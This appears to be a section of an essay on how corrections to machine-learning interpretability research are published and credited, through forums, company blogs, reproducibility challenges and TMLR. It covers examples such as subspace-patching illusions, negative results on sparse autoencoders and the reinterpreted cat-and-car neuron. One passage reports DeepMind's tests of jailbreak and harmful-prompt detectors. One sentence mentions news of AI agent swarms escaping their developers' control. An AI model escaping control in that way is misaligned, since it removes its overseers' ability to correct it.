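Some people think main conference tracks already handle corrections adequately. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that NeurIPS accepted and gave an award to a 2021 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues on deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The paper re-examined results from more than 16 prominent papers and found that many of the supposed improvements weren't real. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of those papers were six years old when the correction appeared, and that the field had wasted a lot of effort in the meantime. The interpretability cases support the objection only for corrections that introduce new tests and address famous work.

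A second worry is that a track for refutations would attract nit-picking, feuds, or organized campaigns against highly cited researchers. The proposers answer that reviewers would reject trivial or insulting submissions and that the researchers being criticized could respond. The rules would probably keep out insults, but rewarding critiques for the influence of their targets still gives people a reason to go after the same few famous researchers, even politely. Disputes in interpretability have been friendly, which is some comfort, although those critics volunteered without a track to encourage them.

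Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", which proposed a defence against adversarial examples. Another team announced that the defence wasn't robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. The proposers would guard against this with strict standards and perhaps several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers. That might catch some errors, but reviewers would have the same few weeks that the proposers consider too short for finding deep flaws in ordinary papers. If a mistaken refutation were published, its authors would have no official way to attach a correction unless the conference also introduced errata.

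## Corrections in forum posts, company blogs and public comments

A researcher who finds an error in an interpretability paper can describe it on a forum, a blog or social media the same afternoon, without a reviewer asking whether the finding is novel. Many original claims first appeared on blogs and forums, so a correction posted there often reaches the people who read the claim. The benefit to the researcher who posts the correction depends a lot on the outlet.

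### How the outlets work

LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller forum for AI safety research. Only members can post there, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the total, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays them. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so a well-argued objection can earn high karma even from readers who think it is wrong.

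Every December, LessWrong users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which have held up best. This gives people a reason to revisit old claims and record problems found since. But only posts that enough people remember get nominated, so a little-read correction may never be reviewed.

No survey seems to compare the readers of these outlets, so the table below relies on how the sites work.

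| Outlet | Usual readers | Who checks it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Safety researchers and interested amateurs | Anyone who comments | Years, though authors can edit their posts |
| Company research blogs | Other labs, customers, journalists | Colleagues, and sometimes outsiders before release | As long as the company keeps the site up |
| X threads | Mostly the author's followers | Anyone who replies | Until the author or the platform deletes them |
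| OpenReview comments | Reviewers, and the few others who open a paper's review page | The paper's authors, if they answer | Years, next to the reviews |
| GitHub issues | People trying to run the code | Whoever maintains the code | As long as the repository stays public |

Researchers can cite forum posts, company blogs and public comments, and some do. The reference list of Lan and colleagues includes at least five forum posts and Farnik's post on X, but they were writing about informal discussion, so they probably cite more of it than most people would. It is harder to find out how employers weigh such work. Anthropic has told applicants on its careers page to put an insightful blog post at the top of their résumé, which suggests that a good forum correction can help someone get a job at an AI company. A university committee that counts publications would probably give the correction much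 less weight.

GitHub issues work best for plain bugs. If the maintainers accept a fix, the repository records who wrote it, but readers who only download the paper won't see the correction.

OpenReview, the site where ICLR publishes its reviews, puts a comment right beside the paper it criticizes, but few people seem to look there. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a comment in which Schaeffer argued that an ICLR 2025 submission had deliberately suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviews, rejected the submission. Someone more senior overruled the decision, and the conference gave the paper a spotlight. (This is Schaeffer's side of the story, and he and his co-authors concede that such anecdotes probably have another side.)

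Companies can use their blogs to publish replications that a conference might reject as unoriginal. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats a method that Anthropic researchers published earlier in 2025 for mapping how features influence one another. Goodfire dates the replication to 11 June 2025 on its research page and lists it as fundamental research alongside its original work. This arrangement is good for employees because the company pays for the replication whether or not anyone cites it. But the company decides what goes on the blog, and outsiders can't see what it leaves out.

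### An illusion in subspace patching

Subspace patching is a form of activation patching that copies only the part of a component's activations that lies along a chosen direction, which researchers hope represents a single concept. If $h$ is the component's list of activations in the run they are changing, $h'$ is the list from the other run, and $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched activations are

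$$h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction $v$ until patching along it changes the model's answer as expected. The natural conclusion is that the model stores the concept in that direction.

In August 2023, Georg Lange, Alex Makelov and Neel Nanda argued in an Alignment Forum post, "An interpretability illusion for activation patching of arbitrary subspaces", that this conclusion could be wrong. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose it receives a number $x$, sets its hidden neurons to $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is $x$, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always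 zero.

Suppose we now patch along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third neuron. Patching from a run with $x' = 7$ into a run with $x = 3$ changes the hidden neurons from $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(5, 2, 3)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 3 = 7$, as if the input had been 7. The patch does this by taking the difference between the runs from the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, and passing it to the output through the second, which is normally silent. A researcher who saw this result would wrongly conclude that the network keeps its input in the first two neurons. Lange, Makelov and Nanda called directions like the first neuron's disconnected and directions like the second's dormant.

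Real language models have many dimensions where this can happen. The hidden layer in each MLP block, whose units researchers usually call neurons, is typically four times as wide as the block's output. At least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later, and some of them are likely to correlate with the concept of interest. A training procedure that optimizes only for a successful patch does not penalize using them.

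The team posted a full preprint, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, in November 2023. They demonstrated the illusion in a small language model on two tasks, identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, and recalling facts. They also showed a case where subspace patching worked properly, because earlier circuit analysis had established where to look. They used the recall task to offer an explanation for what Hase and colleagues had found. An edit to a layer's weights can work much like one of these patches, activating a dormant path, so it can succeed in a layer that doesn't normally store the fact. ICLR accepted the paper in 2024.

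Zhengxuan Wu (not the Wu of the group-operations paper), Geiger and colleagues responded in January 2024 with a preprint called "A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s 'Interpretability Illusion' Arguments". They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad. It involves splitting a direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they read, and Wu and colleagues showed that intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions when split this way. The test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov, Lange and Nanda themselves considered sound. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the three had trained and evaluated the directions, but they said that the criticism had moved the field forward.

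The reply does not dispute the arithmetic of the three-neuron network. The two sides still disagree about which cases should be called illusions and how often they occur in careful work. On either view, researchers shouldn't conclude from a successful patch alone that they have found where a model stores a concept. They should also check that the part of the direction that later layers read varies with the concept when nothing is patched.

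Makelov, Lange and Nanda lost little credit by posting their correction on a forum. The post established that they had the idea first, and they could still publish the paper at a conference afterwards. But the correction now has two titles to cite, and Lan and colleagues cited the forum post in 2026, so anyone counting citations of the correction would have to look for both.

### DeepMind's negative results on SAEs

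In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results about SAEs on the Alignment Forum. The previous year the team had released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs, so it was largely correcting its own expectations. A team member had already raised some of the doubts publicly in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questioning the assumption behind the search for features while stressing that the post didn't speak for the team.

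The main experiment tested whether SAEs help detect prompts with harmful intent. The researchers wanted a detector that would still work on unfamiliar prompts, including jailbreaks, which people write to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. They compared SAE features with an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the raw activations.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
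| One SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training data |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted the training data, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts |
| SAE features after further SAE training on chat data | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt from the SAE | Also clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts |

The last comparison is the most informative. The final probe could use everything the SAE had kept and still did worse, so the SAE must have lost information relevant to harmful intent. Poor performance from a detector limited to 20 features is weaker evidence, since 20 may just be too few.

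The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental patterns in the dataset, which the team then removed. The researchers pointed out that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because without the cleaning the linear probe might have learned those patterns and generalized worse.

The team then made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several. It turned to other topics, such as comparing a model before and after further training. In December 2025 its members described a broader change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They argued for prioritizing methods that make measurable progress on concrete safety problems over attempts to reverse-engineer networks completely.

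A conference reviewer could reasonably have asked for more than one main task, and Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing tasks are much stronger evidence. The forum let the team publish a modest experiment together with its decision about what to work on next, which has no obvious place in a conference paper. That decision probably persuaded more people than the experiment did. Readers could see that researchers who had put a lot of work into SAEs were now working on something else. A newcomer who dropped SAEs for that reason would have been relying more on the team's judgment than on its data.

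The general finding has since become common knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* tells a general audience that attempts to use such feature maps mostly failed to beat simpler methods. The passage doesn't name the researchers who found this, so the good uptake brings them very little credit.

### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The article made this neuron a standard example of polysemanticity, in which one neuron seems to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation became superposition, which would force unrelated concepts to share neurons. If that explanation is right, studying neurons one at a time is mostly hopeless, which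 is the main reason for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. This fits the report in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that the neuron also fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

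He also took back a second piece of evidence. The 2020 article showed a car feature apparently spreading into a set of dog neurons, and the researchers interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second example.

He explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up related meanings during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the two meanings were unrelated. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to ordinary design problems. When he retrained the network with later architectural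 improvements but the same size and data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

The most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations, which can mean different things. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He removed the overall figure from a draft but put it back because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

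Many people compared the 90% with the figure from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi, who otherwise welcomed the essay, points out that the two figures aren't comparable, because both the model and the standard are different. In 2023 the researchers had one model write an explanation of a neuron and another use it to predict the neuron's activations, then scored how well the predictions matched. Having "one main job" is an easier standard to meet.

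Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points in either direction, but the figure could change far more depending on how "one main meaning" is defined.

### Nanda's objections, the revision and the first outside check

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too broadly and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also said in Hindustan Times that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects, for example,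 might mean something quite different, and possibly dangerous, when it fires together with another one.

The first objection is hard to settle with examples. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired on "pr", on apparently random strings from web addresses, and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" again. This case is convincing, but someone who keeps looking for a common theme will sometimes find one by chance. A broad label such as "pointed things" also fits more images than "cats" while predicting less about each. A fairer test would be to give the label to someone else and ask them to predict which new inputs activate the neuron, as the 2023 project did with a model.

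Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. The original had said that the neuron was "not a cat and car neuron". According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. This small change moves him a little closer to his critics. It took him only fifteen days, whereas a paper in conference proceedings would have stayed as it was. But people who had read the first version, or the news stories about it, had no particular reason to come back and look for changes.

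The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis", has since appeared. His colleague Curt Tigges and others released it in November, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), dated 28 November. One experiment measures how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word). Tigges and colleagues kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

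That figure came from one model and left out an extra expert that is always active. inneratom-ai calculated that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when that expert is included. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same 2.9% limit.

The post then applied the limit to 23 open models. Bigger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

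| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. This somewhat supports Nanda's second worry. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a full account of one prediction by the largest model might involve hundreds of thousands of them. But the post's title overstates the result, because the experiment counted neurons and didn't test what any of them mean. inneratom-ai promised a separate study to test the 90% claim. No independent test of that claim seems to have been available at the end of November 2026.

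### Why the essay got so much attention

Cammarata's essay got a very enthusiastic reception for an unreviewed working hypothesis. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that its publication "may be one of the most important single days in deep learning history". He was more careful in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. There he warned that Cammarata could well be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what they imply. Perhaps the longer format encouraged him to hedge.

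Cammarata's reputation clearly helped. Ball introduced him as a pioneer, and IBTimes UK wrote that few people were better placed to question the theory. This was partly reasonable, because he knew the old evidence well and people tend to believe someone who admits their own mistake. But his experience with InceptionV1 is much weaker evidence about Qwen3-32B, and the 90% figure deserved as much scrutiny as if a stranger had reported it. He also benefited from both the original claim and its correction, while a stranger who pointed out the V shape in 2021 might have received little more than a polite reply.

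Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, had an interest in the idea that neural networks are already clean. The company's pitch is that people can understand, debug and design AI models much as they do ordinary software, which is easier to believe if that idea is true. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire had raised money at a valuation of $1.25 billion (the article's text gives the amount raised as $150 million, not $125 million). But Cammarata was also saying that researchers could often do without SAEs, which Goodfire itself had trained and released, so the essay wasn't simply an advertisement.

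The news was also welcome. *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a digest of the magazine's coverage, notes that the essay followed a summer in which swarms of AI agents had escaped their developers' control. Zvi quotes someone who saw OpenAI staff from outside interpretability react ecstatically on social media, while interpretability researchers thought the essay was fine. If that was typical, the excitement came mainly from the people least able to judge the evidence. In the digest, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

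The author, the employer and the good news all favoured the essay, so their effects can't be separated. The post by inneratom-ai had none of these advantages, and a day after publication it had one point of karma and no comments. But it was also a first post on a narrow measurement, and one day is a short time. DeepMind's post shows that specialists will pay attention to bad news, at least from a famous team. The old reading of the cat-and-car neuron was also bad news, and it spread widely under the names of Olah and Cammarata, although the article around it was mostly optimistic. Reputation therefore seems to explain attention within the field better than good news does, though the good news probably mattered more outside it.

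### Arguments for and against informal outlets

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that disputes on social media can be decided by how many people an author can reach instead of by the evidence. They add that such disputes often become personal and leave out researchers who don't use the platform. Informal critics are also at a disadvantage because a published paper's authors can point to peer review and wait for people to lose interest. Schaeffer and colleagues say junior researchers suffer most, because they have less experience judging which side is right and may blame themselves when they can't reproduce a famous result. These are some of their reasons for wanting a conference track for refutations.

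Their warning about reach applies more to the Cammarata essay than to the subspace dispute, where both sides included well-known researchers and made technical arguments. Peer review doesn't remove the influence of reputation either, particularly when a preprint has made the authors' names public.

Lan and colleagues worry about corrections getting lost. Useful comments on a paper may be spread over X threads, forum posts, private messages and Discord servers, where they are hard for newcomers to find and may be deleted. They add that this material may be missing from AI models' training data, so asking a chatbot about a paper's known problems may not help.

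Speed is the clearest advantage of informal outlets. Lange, Makelov and Nanda warned other researchers about three months before the preprint and well before the ICLR meeting. Nanda's objections to Cammarata were in the press within weeks, and the first outside measurements took 44 days. Informal outlets also have no novelty test, so people can report a confirmation, a small bug or a negative result on a single task. Critics can also answer each other directly. inneratom-ai ended a post by asking people at Goodfire to point out any mistakes, which they could do in the comments.

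None of this makes anyone look for errors. Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron more than six years after *Zoom In*, although a forum post would have been enough to suggest the new interpretation at any time. He says the answer was obvious almost immediately once he looked at the familiar grid of cats and cars and asked what single thing it might show.

### A platform for continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues want to keep the speed of informal discussion while making it easier to find and more rewarding. They propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments, and others could comment on or continue the work at any time. Each experiment would have a repository containing its hypotheses, evidence and code. Verified experts could review it, anonymously if they preferred. A disputed idea could have its own page collecting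 discussions now spread across the internet.

The platform would also record who did what. A user's profile could include a portfolio of reviews, another of replications and negative results that never became papers, and a list of smaller contributions, such as a correction to part of someone else's experiment. Lan and colleagues compare these to profiles on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and GitHub, where a record of contributions can help someone get a job. This is aimed at the right problem, but a portfolio will help someone get hired only if employers take it seriously, and they say only that it could serve as a résumé if that became accepted practice. The platform's anonymity options also conflict with giving credit. A junior researcher who hides her name while criticizing a senior one is protected, but she gets no public credit unless she later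 reveals who she is.

Users would also debate guidelines for good experiments and revise them as evidence came in. For instance, someone might propose that every circuit study run a particular test, and others could link to experiments where that test gave misleading results. Lan and colleagues want these guidelines to be minimal, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

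The most ambitious part of the platform would track which claims depend on which. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as very dubious and alert the people following those claims. AI agents could help trace the dependencies, a system of weighted logical rules would estimate how much confidence each claim deserved, and humans would check the results.

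That could increase uptake a lot, but automatic downgrades could easily lower confidence too much. Suppose researchers would give a claim an 80% chance of being true if a certain assumption holds, and 50% if it doesn't, because of other evidence. If their confidence in the assumption drops from 90% to 20%, their confidence in the claim should fall from 77% to 56%, which doesn't make the claim very dubious. The theory of superposition is similar, because the cat-and-car neuron was a famous example of it but never the only evidence.

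Someone would also have to decide when an assumption has failed. After Makelov, Lange and Nanda's paper, the platform might have warned everyone who had used distributed alignment search. Two months later, its operators would have had to decide whether to withdraw the warning because of Wu and colleagues' reply.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users and that they haven't recruited any yet. They plan to test interest through surveys and workshops. Getting the first users will be difficult, because a critic who wants people to see a correction now is better off posting it on LessWrong, which already has readers.

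## Corrections in reproducibility challenges, blog-post tracks and workshops

Reproducibility challenges, blog-post tracks and workshops review corrections, unlike forums, where anyone can post one. Their reviewers are usually more sympathetic to work that re-examines an existing result than those for a main track, where a paper has to persuade several reviewers who also look for novelty. All three have published corrections of interpretability claims.

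### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR 2018. Participants claimed a paper, tried to reproduce its main results and wrote a report. By the third challenge, which covered papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, participants could talk to the authors on OpenReview, where all the reports stayed public. Reviewers picked a few reports for ReScience, a journal that publishes reproductions in computational science.

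*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) gives figures for the first three reproducibility challenges, and *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for two later ones.

| Challenge | Papers claimed | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | No figure |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 26 reviewed |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 84 reviewed |
| 2021 | No figure | 102 submitted |
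| 2022 | No figure | 74 submitted, 45 accepted |

The 173 papers claimed in 2019 were about 12% of those NeurIPS had accepted, a high share by the field's standards. But there were fewer than half as many reviewed reports as claimed papers. Some teams probably ran out of time. Others may have failed to reproduce the result and assumed the fault was theirs, in which case the challenge lost some of the reports readers most needed.

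The 2022 challenge accepted 61% of its submissions, which suggests that a competent report had a good chance of acceptance. The main track of NeurIPS 2019 accepted 21%, but the two groups of papers are very different, so the gap doesn't show that a given correction was three times as likely to be accepted by the challenge.

The ML Reproducibility Challenge's organizers admitted in *Announcing MLRC 2023* that publishing in ReScience brought little credit. Few machine-learning researchers knew the journal, and Google Scholar didn't index it properly, so some citations of a report might not have counted toward its authors' totals. Participants also had no conference session where they could present their work until 2022. Reviewers had to read the original paper as well as the report, which was about twice the usual work, and many of their reviews weren't very informative.

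The organizers were also unhappy with many of the reports. Over 90% of papers now came with code, and some teams just ran it and compared the numbers. Several teams would choose the same paper because it needed only one ordinary graphics card. The organizers had tried to reduce this duplication by having teams register their plans, but stopped because registration was too hard to administer.

From 2023 the organizers required participants to publish first in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), the journal that accepted Kirsch's critical paper. They also announced that they discouraged simple reproductions and preferred studies that tested whether a claim generalizes, ideally across several papers. This makes the reports more interesting, but it also brings back a mild form of the novelty requirement that drives people away from main tracks, because a team that only shows that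 a result is wrong has to add something else.

### TMLR's criteria and the NeurIPS track

TMLR's editors judge a submission on whether the evidence supports its claims and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. In the *Acceptance Criteria*, they tell reviewers not to reject work for lacking novelty or impact. Their example of a paper that could fail the second test is a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments and draws no general lesson.

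A careful failure to reproduce an influential result should pass review at TMLR, since people who rely on the result would want to know. A plain confirmation has a weaker case. TMLR also has a Reproducibility Certification for accepted papers whose main purpose is to reproduce other work. Its reviewers' guidelines require "significant added value" beyond simple verification, so a paper that only confirms a result may not qualify.

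Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, counted 22 of these certifications in 2024, up from 8 in 2023. TMLR published over 900 papers in 2024, so about 2% of them carried the label. The certifications don't go only to replications. TMLR announced in June 2025 that it had given one to a paper introducing NeoBERT, which, judging by the paper's title, is a new language model.

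TMLR is fairly quick and accepts most of what it reviews. In 2024 the median short paper got a decision in 97 days, compared with 126 days at NeurIPS. TMLR accepted 69% of submissions, or 51% counting those that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. It also takes submissions all year, so someone submitting a correction doesn't have to wait for a deadline.

The challenge became a one-day conference at Princeton University in August 2025. The ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2025* (2025) lists a keynote by Soumith Chintala titled "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited". For 2026 the organizers arranged for the challenge to be an official NeurIPS track, with presentations in Sydney in December. They describe each change of venue as a way to increase the incentive for reproducibility work in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), and write that "negative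 results and partial failures to reproduce are as valuable as confirmations".

NeurIPS's reproducibility track is the closest thing so far to the refutations track that Schaeffer and colleagues want, though it falls short in some ways. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires papers to be accepted by TMLR first, and a committee then briefly checks that they fit the track. The papers appear in TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's. TMLR papers could already reach the conference through its general Journal Track, for which NeurIPS (2026) selected 64 that year. The new track mainly adds a place reserved for reproducibility, which may matter to someone explaining to an employer what their paper was for.

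Reproducibility must be the central focus, so a paper arguing that a reproducible result means something other than what was claimed may not qualify. The target must also have appeared in a leading conference or journal since the start of 2025. This excludes many interpretability claims, including those about the cat-and-car neuron, which were published before 2025, and any that exist only on a company's blog, even if hundreds of people are building on them.

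### Two reports on the same paper

The challenge has produced many reports on explanation methods, often by students at the University of Amsterdam. Two reports from 2025 deal with the same original claim.

Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what a language model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues argued that a few attention heads largely decide which answer wins. (An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own set of attention weights.) To test this, they changed how strongly the last position $i$ attends to the false answer at position $j$:

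$$A'_{ij} = \alpha A_{ij}.$$

They multiplied this weight in two heads of GPT-2 small and three heads of Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, and the share of factual answers rose to about 50% in both models. Paying more attention to "Google" makes the model less likely to write it because these heads lower the score of the word they attend to.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, had to assemble the code from several repository branches and fix errors in it, and then checked the data. Ortu and colleagues had written that they kept only prompts whose fact the model could already produce. This matters because a model that can't name the maker of the iPhone has no competing fact to suppress. When Dotsinski and colleagues tested each model's 10,000 prompts without the "Redefine" sentence, Pythia answered 9,137 correctly, but GPT-2 only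 5,179.

They built properly filtered datasets and found that the main results recurred in both models, so the filtering error, though large, barely affected the conclusions. Ortu and colleagues had also made a smaller claim, that factual information is located at the subject's position ("iPhone"). For Pythia, neither the new results nor the original ones supported it.

The claim also applied less broadly than it had seemed to. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, far fewer heads specialized in one answer or the other. More than half of GPT-2's original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and in some categories the subject itself contained the answer, as in a question about who makes the Honda Civic. Changing the heads had little effect in subject areas with few prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues tried a second dataset with different subjects, but only 228 of its 8,346 prompts passed the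 filtering, so they treated those results as tentative. The final experiments took 57 hours on one high-end graphics card, which is little compute for such a thorough check.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reproduced most of the original results, but questioned the explanation. The heads might suppress statements that contradict facts stored in the model, or they might suppress copying of any kind. Both would produce the same result when the statement in the prompt is false. Campregher and colleagues therefore put true statements in the prompt, and found that strengthening the heads made the model less likely to repeat those too. The heads suppress copying in general, and favoured facts in the original experiment only because the copied answer was always wrong.

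That corrects the explanation and leaves the measurements intact. The correction wasn't wholly new, since McDougall and colleagues had already described one of the GPT-2 heads as a general suppressor of copying. The student team connected the two papers and ran the test that distinguished the explanations. They also repeated the intervention on randomly chosen heads to check that changing attention anywhere wouldn't produce the same effect.

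Having two reports on the same paper was useful here, although the organizers of the challenge regarded such duplication as wasted effort. Campregher and colleagues used the original datasets and repeated the description of how Ortu and colleagues had filtered them. Dotsinski and colleagues, who set out to test how far the results generalize, had found that description to be wrong. A reader needs both reports to know what remains of the original claim. The teams weren't fully independent, because Maria Heuss of Amsterdam co-wrote both reports.

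### A method that failed to reproduce

A third report, *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* (2024), was much more negative. LICO trains image classifiers with the help of text, which its inventors claimed would make saliency maps easier to interpret and classification more accurate. The replicators' results supported neither claim. Accuracy fell in every case, and the maps were no better when the replicators measured them, looked at them, or compared them with labels showing where the objects were.

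This is close to a plain refutation, and it shows that the outlet also accepts reports in which the main finding doesn't hold up. People considering LICO may not find the report, though, because the challenge's rules don't require a notice on the original paper.

Explanation methods seem to be popular targets for replication. In the summer of 2025, TMLR certified the study by Campregher and colleagues and studies of SLICE, a method that explains image classifications. It also certified work on a type of image classifier that bases its predictions on named concepts, which it announced in mid-June. Explanation papers often come with small models and public code, so a student team can test them in a few weeks. This is a more likely reason for their popularity with replicators than that the methods are unusually unreliable.

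### Whether course credit replaces career credit

The University of Amsterdam requires its master's students in AI to take a month-long, full-time course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency, in which groups reproduce a published algorithm, as *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the instructors encouraged students to submit to the reproducibility challenge in the course's second year, and ReScience accepted nine of the students' reports.

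Most participants in the 2022 reproducibility challenge were students on machine-learning courses. In 2019, participation was highest at universities where a professor set the challenge as a final project. This suggests that much of the checking happened because instructors assigned it.

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so three or four students can put in roughly 500 to 600 hours, minus lecture time. That would cover both the 25-hour check and the 150-hour write-up in the earlier worked example, with plenty of time left over. Students also pass whether or not the paper holds up, so they still get credit if they spend the month confirming it.

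But a grade rewards only the first report. A team that wants to publish in TMLR has to answer reviewers for months after the course ends, and the only reward for that work is the prospect of a publication. For a master's student with no papers, a certified journal article could make a real difference to a PhD application. Course credit seems to replace career credit as the incentive to check a paper, but not as the incentive to turn that check into a public correction.

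Students also take the course only once. By the time they know how to find a badly filtered dataset, they have moved on to their own projects, and the next group starts from scratch. The teachers accumulate the experience. Two of Amsterdam's teachers, Maurits Bleeker and Samarth Bhargav, helped select reports for the 2022 challenge. This was a sensible use of their expertise, but it also meant that people from the university supplying many of the reports helped judge the competition.

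The supply of checks depends on teachers and on the papers they choose. If all checks came from courses, expensive results on very large models would probably go unchecked, as would claims that take more than a month to understand.

### Reproduction by coding agents

In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to remove labour as a limit on reproducing papers by inviting people to run coding agents on ICML 2026 papers and publish logs of what the agents found. *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. An automated judge checked the logs and ranked the results on a leaderboard.

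According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

Those numbers are far larger than any in the challenge's history, but they are much weaker evidence about each paper. An automated judge can easily treat a scaled-down experiment as a contradiction, and the summary lists small-scale tests and missing materials as problems. The 23% is better read as a list of papers for someone to look at. The event covered the whole conference, so it doesn't give a failure rate for interpretability. If the leads are good, agents could make the checking stage take very little effort and leave people to confirm the results and write them up.

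### Distill and the ICLR Blogposts track

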